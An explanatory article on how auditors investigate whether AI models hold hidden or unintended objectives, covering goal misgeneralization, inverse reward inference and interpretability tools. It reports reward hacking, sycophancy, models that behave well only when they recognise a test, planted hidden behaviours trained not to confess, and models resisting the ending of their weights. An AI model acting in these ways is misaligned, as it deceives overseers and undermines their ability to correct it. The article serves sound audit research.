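# Auditing the Goals of AI Systems: Methods and Professional Practice

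## What it means to audit an AI system's objectives

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether an AI model has objectives or tendencies that its developer did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors" and calls it a key challenge for the safe release of advanced models. Companies that build such models now run these audits themselves and publish their findings in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Outside organisations have started to check that work, and governments have begun to write laws about who may audit AI and what an auditor must examine.

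An objective, or goal, is an outcome that a model's choices systematically favour across varied situations. For example, a chess program's moves tend towards checkmate whatever the opening, opponent or time limit. Its programmers put that objective in by hand. Nobody does this for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so someone has to find out after it is built what its choices favour. Good behaviour in tests is not enough to identify a model's objective, because different objectives can produce the same good behaviour until the situation changes.

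### How training leaves the objective open

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that turn text into a probability for every possible next word fragment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages by which developers set these weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The resulting base model can continue almost any text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, they score answers the model produces and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check.

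All of these steps act on outputs, and nobody enters a goal at any point. If two goals would lead to the same outputs on every training example, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this situation, calling it goal-environment ambiguity. Which goal the network learns then depends on things the developer mostly did not choose, such as which is easier to learn.

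The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), presented at a conference in 2022. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent became good at the game, and anyone watching would have said it was trying to get the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before.

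The reward was correct on every level the agent had played. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They also found that, at least in this game, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, replicated the failure and found that scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to fix it. Both remedies depend on knowing which two goals the training data must separate. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but with a general-purpose assistant, the developer would have to think of every stand-in for the intended goal that the training data happens to reward.

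Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten small and mid-sized open models on multiple-choice school mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. One Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights picked A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the problems right, compared with 67% when the same model was trained on shuffled options. Some larger Qwen models kept solving the problems despite being trained with the identical reward. An ambiguous reward therefore does not always lead a model to learn the wrong goal, but auditors cannot tell from the training score which models did.

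With more capable systems, the possible motives are more worrying. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 post on the research discussion site Alignment Forum, lists motives that would all produce the same behaviour in training. A model might seek reward for its own sake. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and perform well in training because that leads to deployment, where it has more to gain. Or it might have no overarching aim, only a patchwork of habits that happened to score well. A model of any of these kinds would exploit a loophole in a test, but they would behave differently after release. The model with a long-term goal would have a motive to disable oversight, while the patchwork of habits is unlikely to produce a competent new strategy. This is a theoretical argument, and it assumes that training has a single best behaviour and finds it. It explains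 why an auditor would care about a model's motive even when the recorded behaviour is the same.

### Three meanings of "the model has objective X"

When people say a model has objective X, they may mean that X predicts its behaviour, that something inside it represents X and steers its choices, or that its output describes X as its objective. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

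The behavioural claim is the most modest, and support for it has to come from situations where X and its rivals recommend different actions. To distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" in CoinRun, a level with the coin in the middle is more useful than ten thousand ordinary levels, where both goals recommend the same actions. The claim is also better supported if the system's choices are consistent with one another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small maze agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour, then offered them pairs of objects to choose between. Training had not constrained those choices, but when the researchers gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from a first round of training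 also persisted through a second round with a different target. These are toy mazes, but the finding is a reason not to infer a model's objective simply from the last thing its developer trained it to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that behaviour can ever identify a goal precisely. A mouse in a maze might be after cheese, this particular piece of cheese, any food at all, or an end to its hunger. Each finer description calls for another test, and there is always a finer description. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a better or worse fit between a formal model and the system it describes. That seems right, and it also applies to formal methods for inferring goals from a record of behaviour, but an auditor can still do useful work. The difference between seeking approval in general and seeking the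 current user's approval matters only if the two lead a model to behave differently somewhere people will use it, and a test in that setting can tell them apart.

The internal claim is stronger and needs evidence both that the network represents X and that this representation steers its choices. To test the first, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a fact from the network's internal activity. To test the second, they alter that activity and see whether the choices change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The probes recovered the rough location of the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were sensible on the map the probes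 decoded, which suggests a blurry map more than a missing goal. Altering a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the moves. They shifted only when the researchers altered all layers at once, which leaves open whether the representation steers the model's choices.

Without that link, an auditor could have misread the CoinRun agent. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimate peaked at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall, and it kept running right all 114 times it got there. An auditor who had examined only the critic would have wrongly reported that the agent was heading for the wall.

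Rajcic and Søgaard argue that networks do not encode goals in any one readable form. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier using the raw weights could not determine which task each network had learned. This is a good reason not to expect one signature per goal, but it is weaker evidence against probes, which use a network's activations as it runs.

Another method is self-report. It is easy to get a model to state its goals, but hard to show that the statement carries information about that model in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pushback, and compared the predictions with measured rates across nine behavioural tests. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions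 for "capable AI agents in general" matched the measured rates just as well, at 0.28. The models were apparently drawing on a general picture of how assistants behave. For harmful behaviours, they also gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

A model's written reasoning can also disagree with its final answer. One of the models that Mishra and colleagues trained to favour option A reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option. This happened in 19% of cases when measured by a simple numerical check, and in 66% when judged by another language model.

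However, what a developer teaches a model to say about itself may change what it does, which is a reason to record self-reports and test them. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models on text that described what the models are but included no preferences or actions. After models learned to identify themselves with their weights, the rate at which they rejected an operation that would end those weights rose by 45 percentage points.

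### If the model is only playing a part

Some researchers think the search for a model's goals rests on a mistake. A base model has learned from an enormous range of human writing and can continue a text in countless voices, and on this view the helpful assistant is one of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down", with no hidden entity pursuing its own agenda behind the characters. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that such an agent has no literal desires, not even a desire to help, and does not keep to a single character throughout a conversation. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, takes a similar view in a 2026 post on its "persona selection model", in which language models resemble actors or authors and the assistant is one of their characters.

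Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can literally have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the main philosophical theories of what it takes for an internal state to represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. That would make talk of a goal inside the model less metaphorical. But representing a goal is different from having one, just as an actor playing Macbeth can represent ambition without being ambitious. The dispute will probably continue through several more generations of models.

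Even if the role-play view is correct, an auditor can still establish which characters appear, under what conditions, how often, and what they do with an email account or a code repository. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* itself acknowledges that once role-play has real effects through tools such as email, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot". Sheshadri and colleagues built test models that each play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with a hidden habit. An auditor can look for that habit whether or not PRISM-4 is more than a character.

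The objection does limit how far a finding generalizes. If no stable goal ties the characters together, good conduct from one is weak evidence about the others. The auditor has to vary the setting more widely and report rates of behaviour in named situations rather than a verdict on the model's true aims. Despite their doubts about goals, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend a similar approach, running agents in realistic simulations and observing what persists as the constraints change. They acknowledge that the results then depend on how closely the simulation resembles real use.

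### Alignment audits and their neighbours

Several other checks go by similar names, and the CoinRun agent shows how they differ. A capability test measures what a system can do. The agent would have passed, since it could cross a level full of enemies even after the coin moved. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. A red team might well have found a level where the agent skipped the coin, and could have stopped there because it had found a failure. An alignment audit also has to determine what goal the agent was pursuing.

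A compliance audit examines whether the developer ran the tests its own policy promised, kept the records and reported incidents. Illinois law requires audits of roughly this kind. A company could pass one with a model that runs past every coin, provided its rules never mentioned coins. Certification ends in a formal statement that a product, an organisation or a person meets a published standard, so its value depends on that standard. Arghal and colleagues observe that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, so for now certification could cover an auditor's procedure but hardly a model's goals.

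A single engagement can include these checks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose broad outside audits that would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. The risks they list include harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal, misuse, theft of the model, and social effects such as addiction. They warn against judging a company by tests of a model in isolation, because risk also depends on the surrounding software, the hardware and the people who make decisions. Conversely, a company's well-kept records are no evidence about what a model's choices favour.

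### From scope to report

An audit of an AI system's objectives starts by defining its scope, which covers the model version, the product it runs in, the tools it can use, and the concerns to be investigated. These concerns need to be specific enough that evidence could show an auditor's answer to be wrong. For example, an auditor can test whether the system favours its developer's products when users ask for advice, but "Is it aligned?" is too vague to test in this way.

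The auditor's access to the model determines which claims the audit can address. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, which is enough to test behavioural claims and collect self-reports. Testing claims about the model's internals requires white-box access, which adds the weights and internal activity. Black-box access varies. A member of the public gets a chat window, while an auditor may be able to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, or have the model write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues class both techniques as black-box tools because neither requires access to the model's internals. Their white-box tools include sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into many features, some of them interpretable, and steering vectors, which push that activity in a chosen direction.

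Neither kind of access covers the company's own files. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and governance records and to interview staff, with the depth of access in proportion to the audit's scope. For a question about objectives, the training process may be the most useful of these. An auditor who knew that the coin had never moved during training would have known to build a level with the coin in a different place.

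Elicitation means getting a model to show behaviour or reveal information that ordinary questions do not bring out. A model with a secret loyalty to one country will not show it when asked for a recipe, so the auditor has to construct situations in which the loyalty would matter. This has become harder because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

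Odd transcripts then suggest a hypothesis, which the auditor confirms by finding a case where it could fail. The permeable wall in CoinRun was such a case, because "run right" and "run to the wall" fit every earlier level equally well. In another case, Mishra and colleagues gave their most susceptible model a choice between a harmful act, listed as option A, and honest work. It chose the harmful act in 84% of 50 samples, and an auditor who stopped there might have reported that the model preferred harm. When the researchers moved the harmful act to option B, the rate fell to zero, which showed that the model was picking a letter. This was a single prompt, but swapping the options took almost no effort and overturned the obvious reading.

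Brundage and colleagues ask for audit reports with a standard structure that covers scope, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and level of assurance, and they propose four grades of assurance. Boards and executives would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. They also want reports to state the conditions under which findings expire, since developers keep changing models and the software around them. A report on objectives also needs to include the rival explanations, even those the auditor could not test.

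### Model organisms

When an audit finds nothing, either the model has no hidden objective or the auditor missed it, and a positive finding may be a false alarm. With a commercial model, nobody can look up the answer. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. In a blind auditing game, auditors examine such a model without knowing what, if anything, its makers planted, and the makers score the result. The scores let researchers calculate a success rate and compare tools. Including a few clean models also lets them measure the rate of false alarms.

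A planted flaw has to resemble the real problem in the ways that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models often confessed their planted behaviours when asked, which would make them far too easy to serve as practice for auditing a model that conceals something. They therefore trained the models not to confess and checked that the behaviours survived. The training method can also leave traces that reveal the flaw, and a tool that detects those traces may be useless on a flaw that arose by accident. As a partial safeguard, they planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods of training against confession, producing 56 models.

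## Inferring a model's objective from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an agent's choices a reward function, or rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain them. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave three algorithms for this and suggested two uses, teaching machines by demonstration and finding out what a natural system is optimising. An auditor's aim is much the same as in the second use, but the system being studied is a trained model.

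The inferred reward can support only the behavioural claim about a model's objective, because it need not match anything inside the model.

### From choices to odds

An auditor first needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. If agents always took the best option, a single slip would rule out the correct reward function, so researchers usually assume some noise and make better-rewarded outputs exponentially more likely. For a given prompt, the probability that a model with reward function R produces output o is

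P(o | R) = exp(β R(o)) / Σ exp(β R(o′)),

where the sum runs over every output o′ the model could have produced. The number β sets how reliably the model picks what it favours. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. With only two possible outputs, a and b, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a rather than b | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(a) − R(b)])).

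Bayes' rule then turns observed choices into odds between candidate reward functions. For candidates R₁ and R₂ and data D,

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂) × P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂).

The odds after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by how much better R₁ predicted the data than R₂ did.

Suppose a chatbot's objective is either to give the correct answer (accuracy) or to give the answer the user wants to hear (approval). The auditor starts by considering the two equally likely. In each test, the chatbot chooses between two replies, and each objective assigns a reward of 3 to the reply it favours and 0 to the other. With β = 1, the chatbot chooses the reply its objective favours with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 0.953.

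A user with no opinion on the matter asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra. That reply has a probability of 0.953 under both objectives, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, as they would after a thousand more questions of this kind.

Now a user insists that the capital is Sydney and asks the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot agrees. The probability of that reply was 0.953 if its objective is approval and 0.047 if it is accuracy, so the odds move to 20 to 1 in favour of approval, a probability of about 95%. A second, independent case with the same result would raise the odds to about 400 to 1.

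The odds of 20 to 1 depend on the assumed noise. With β = 0.1, the same reply would move the odds only to 1.35 to 1. In the first case, the evidence cancels only if both objectives favour Canberra by the same margin. If approval favoured it by 2 points instead of 3, each correct answer would shift the odds towards accuracy by a factor of 1.08, but the auditor would have to know the noise rate very precisely to use that evidence.

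Bayes' rule also compares only the candidates on the list. A chatbot that repeats whatever city the user mentions would have confirmed Sydney too. To tell it apart from an approval-seeker, the auditor needs another prompt, such as one in which the user says Sydney is certainly not the capital.

### A test with a known reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied this reasoning to language models whose training reward they knew. They trained open models with 70 million to 8 billion weights to continue web text without becoming toxic, using a separate toxicity classifier as the reward. Before this training, about 12% to 26% of the smaller models' continuations of a fixed set of risky prompts were toxic. Afterwards, the rate was 2% or below for most of those models.

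The audit has three stages: inferring a range of plausible rewards, checking where that inference is unreliable, and training a model on the result. For the first stage, the team had the original and trained versions of each model continue the same prompts for about 20 tokens (word fragments). In each pair, they treated the trained version's text as preferred. The inferred reward therefore describes only what the training changed, not everything the model favours.

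The team considered a continuous range of candidate objectives instead of two. They defined the reward as R(o) = θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numerical features representing the text and θ holds one weight for each feature, so every possible θ is a candidate. Before seeing any data, they gave each weight a bell curve centred on zero, then updated on the pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. The exact result is too complicated to calculate, so they approximated it with a separate bell curve for each weight. Wide curves mean that many different rewards still fit the pairs.

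The team repeated the exercise with helpfulness in place of toxicity, using a public dataset of conversations and a model that scores helpfulness. The results for the two Llama models they compared in most detail were:

| Measure | Toxicity, 1 billion weights | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
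| Single texts: chance that a good one outscores a bad one | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Single texts: average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly, so the method recovered a real signal. But if the audited prompts resembled the risky ones, most pairs contained no toxic text, and some of the accuracy may come from other differences between the two versions, such as tone.

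Bou and colleagues also report very well-calibrated probabilities for pairs, with a mean squared error of 0.053 for the smaller Llama model on toxicity. This is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. It ranks a quarter of the pairs the wrong way round, and for each of those its stated probability is off by at least 0.5, a squared error of at least 0.25. The mean across all pairs should therefore be at least 0.062. The team may have rescaled the probabilities before scoring them, but the ranking figures are safer to rely on.

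### Narrowing the candidates

In the second stage, the team split the pairs into five rounds and started each round from the previous round's result. They tracked the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances and falls as the bell curves narrow. It fell in every round, and for the smaller Llama model on toxicity it ended at −897, compared with −196 when the team ran only one round.

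This is weaker evidence than it seems that five rounds identified the objective better. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the pairs arrive in one batch or five, so if both runs used the same pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 comes from the approximation. If the single round used fewer pairs, the gap partly reflects the extra data. Accuracy on pairs was slightly lower with five rounds (75.2% against 76.0%), although the ranking of single texts improved from 0.80 to 0.83. The curves would also narrow if the true objective were not a weighted sum of these features, but they would narrow around a wrong answer.

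Choosing evidence carefully may help more than dividing it into rounds. In a companion paper, *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate on pairs that the current estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They found that this recovered better rewards than treating all pairs alike. The Sydney question is useful for a similar reason, since easy cases add little new information.

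The second stage also looks for text on which the inferred reward is unreliable. The team inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested which signal best picked out the resulting texts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a standard toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58, the inferred reward about 0.63 to 0.70, and the uncertainty of that reward 0.86 to 0.88. The uncertainty correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with how far a text lay from the training data. With a linear reward, the formula itself produces much of this correlation, because uncertainty grows with the size of a text's features. The uncertainty is useful for flagging unusual text, but a simple distance measure might do nearly as well.

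### Training on the inferred reward

In the third and most demanding stage, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model with the inferred reward in place of the toxicity classifier. If the inferred reward is a good substitute, the new model should behave like the one trained with the classifier.

When trained on the reward from the first round, the model scored well by hardly writing anything, producing fragments such as "Edit. And" in place of sentences. Researchers call this reward hacking. With rewards from the second round onwards, the text stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the original classifier. Training exposed a fault that the ranking scores could have missed, because it pushes a model towards outputs that were not in the original comparison.

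In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar check on a larger scale, using a model with 7 billion weights and five known rewards. They trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contained four responses from the original model. The rank correlation between the network's scores and the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained a fresh model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the first trained model in 48% of comparisons on average, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

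However, they also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one set of answers over another without building a separate reward function. It copied the first model slightly better, with 49.6% of comparisons against 48.1%. A close copy is therefore possible without an explicit account of the objective. The retraining check can show that an inferred reward is inadequate, but not that it is correct.

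An explicit reward has the advantage that an auditor can take it apart. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break their reconstructed reward into features. For a model that had learned to pad its answers, they found 22 suspicious features, in groups such as restating the same point and adding unnecessary caveats. They needed perhaps 100 to 500 known examples of the bad behaviour to find these features, so the method is of limited use against a flaw nobody has thought of.

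### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even unlimited observations can leave several rewards standing. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a large family of changes to a reward never alters the best course of action. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

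R′ = R + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole sequence of moves, the term added for arriving in a state cancels the term subtracted for leaving it. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every course of action, so their ranking does not change.

For example, one delivery robot might earn a reward only when it delivers the parcel. Another might also earn a little for each step towards the door and lose a little for each step away. With suitable amounts, both robots have the same best route. An auditor who saw the robots take only that route could not tell the rewards apart, but would have little need to.

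*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test, under which ambiguity is a problem only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. Auditors want to predict what a model will do in settings nobody has observed. For them, ambiguity is dangerous when the rewards agree in the observed environments but not in all possible ones, as with rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end wall in CoinRun.

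Ng and Russell found that many different rewards can make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, because it makes all actions equally good. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the most. This produces a single answer but adds no evidence that it is correct.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) reports the same ambiguity in a language model with 70 million weights. The researchers saved an inferred reward after each of 60 passes of training. Eight of these were about equally good at separating toxic from harmless text, but some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That choice doesn't help an auditor,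 who is trying to find out what the model already favours.

### Bad planning or a different goal

All these methods assume something about how competently the model pursues its objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions. Observers see only the actions, and for any reward there is some planner that would produce them.

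The chatbot that confirmed Sydney as the answer might be pursuing approval well, pursuing accuracy badly, or following a fixed rule with no objective at all. Its objective might even be to displease its users, with the chatbot consistently choosing the action that serves this objective worst. All four explanations can fit every reply it ever gives.

The paper argues that choosing the simplest account of a system's behaviour does not reveal its goal. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. An account in which the system wants nothing and follows a rule is barely longer than that minimum. A realistic account, with particular goals and weaknesses, is longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

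Language models, like people, make systematic mistakes, which makes it harder to infer their goals from their behavior. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some of the grids their agent had to cross. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. A standard inference method would assign the key some value. The researchers instead suspect a habit, since keys usually mean progress in the games that models have read about, but the moves alone fit both explanations.

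Knowing an AI's goal is not enough to predict its choices, because they also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI whose goal is known and which has learned exactly how two treatments affect its current patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that match everything observed so far but lead to opposite treatment choices for the new patients. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the advantage the AI expects from one treatment over the other could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

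### What can break the ties

Observing an agent in new environments can rule out many rewards that fit its behaviour in the old ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, for agents with a certain kind of noise in their choices, behaviour in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward. Observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors also works, but an auditor has no obvious way to set a language model's discount factor. Arghal and colleagues say that a guarantee from behavioural experiments would require an agent that sees everything relevant, maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new settings, and an observer who is free to design those settings. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

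Observing a system in more environments does not necessarily reduce the ambiguity between its planning and its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers must add "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend made a mistake. For a language model, capability tests can support some of these assumptions. The chatbot's correct answer to the plain question about Australia's capital did not show whether it was aiming for accuracy or approval, but it did show that the chatbot knew the capital. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for its confirming Sydney a moment later.

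Controlled changes to a prompt can test particular explanations, such as whether the user's confidence changed the answer. Evidence from inside the model can reveal what its replies don't, such as whether it represented Canberra as correct while writing Sydney. Beigi and colleagues' features do not provide such evidence because they come from the reconstructed reward network, not the model under audit.

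### From toxicity to a general assistant

The toxicity result carries over best to the similar question of what a particular round of training changed on similar prompts. Even answering that requires the model as it was before the training, which a developer has and an outside auditor may not. The auditor also has to choose features and prompts that could reveal the change. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their linear reward is restrictive for complex behaviour and that poor features can hide the structure of the task.

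A general assistant's objective is much harder to infer. Bou and colleagues scored single continuations of about 20 tokens, while an assistant with tools may take hundreds of steps towards an outcome that can't be seen in any single step. Helpfulness is closer than toxicity to an assistant's purpose, and using a model eight times larger brought almost no improvement for helpfulness. Bellot and colleagues' analysis also suggests caution about rare conditions, because an auditor can rule out fewer choices when the observed data contain few similar cases.

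The worked example is a better guide to what an auditor can do with an assistant today than the full method is. The auditor can name a few objectives, such as accuracy and approval, and build realistic cases in which they conflict. The resulting odds apply to those objectives in that setting, under a stated assumption about noise.

They also depend on the model not recognising the test. Suppose one candidate objective is "seek approval, but be accurate when someone is testing", and a model with this objective would recognise 90% of the auditor's conflict cases as tests. It would give the accurate reply 86% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that really favours accuracy. Each accurate reply would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.1, so the auditor would need about 30 of them to match the factor of 20 from a single case that clearly separates the objectives.

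## Looking for a hidden objective inside the model

An auditor could not tell from conversation alone whether the chatbot that confirmed Sydney as Australia's capital had represented Canberra as the right answer while it wrote. With white-box access, an auditor can examine what the network computes between the question and the reply. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, used this access to look for objectives they had planted in two open models. In every run, the feature at the top of their list was about the planted objective, but they started from prompts already known to bring the objective out.

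### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer receives a list of numbers, changes it and passes it on. These lists are the model's activations. They depend on the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. In the models Wu and Che studied, each list has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers.

Many researchers assume that a network can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, because each concept has its own direction, a pattern spread across the whole list. An activation is then roughly the sum of the few directions that matter at that point in the text. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction d for each active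 feature:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b,

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise, on average,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features used, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose two features with a total strength of 4 leave an error of 0.5, while six features with a total strength of 7 leave an error of 0.1. At λ = 0.1 the six features give the lower loss (0.8 against 0.9), and at λ = 0.2 the two features do (1.3 against 1.5). Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features.

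The features are numbered directions without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages where it is most active and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. They can then check whether the description predicts where the feature is active in new text.

Autoencoders can score well on such checks without recovering the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variation, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. Autoencoders could easily miss an objective that is rarely active. The paper also tested autoencoders trained on a real model with some of the autoencoders' parts frozen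 at, or held near, random values. Labels for the features of these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automatic test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Logit lens, steering vectors and activation oracles

At the end of a language model, a fixed calculation turns the last layer's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same calculation to an earlier layer's activation. On the Sydney question, an auditor might see "Canberra" become the most likely word halfway through the network and "Sydney" overtake it near the end. That would be good evidence that the chatbot had the right answer available, but it wouldn't explain why the chatbot gave the wrong one.

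The logit lens shows only candidates for the next token, so it is poorly suited to finding an objective that takes a sentence to state. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it also produced implausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT Neo models, partly because different layers may represent the same thing differently. The paper introduces a refined version, the tuned lens.

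Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor picks a direction v and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

The direction can be the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A positive α pushes the model towards whatever v represents, and a negative α pushes it away. Wu and Che found features linked to refusing harmful requests, and adding them raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen. Neither model began refusing any of 100 harmless prompts.

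Steering is often unreliable and can have side effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors that work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts, and notes that strong steering can degrade the text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested two Gemma models for eleven kinds of side effect and found that the damage generally grew with the intended effect. A sound test therefore has to measure more than the target behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends measuring the response at several strengths, the effect on behaviour that should stay the same, and any general loss of ability.

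An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, record activations from the model under audit and insert them into the oracle at placeholder tokens in a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The insertion is itself a kind of steering. For an oracle activation h and a recorded activation v,

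h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖,

so the oracle receives the direction of v, rescaled to the size of its own activation. The team trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and guesses at the text before or after the recorded tokens.

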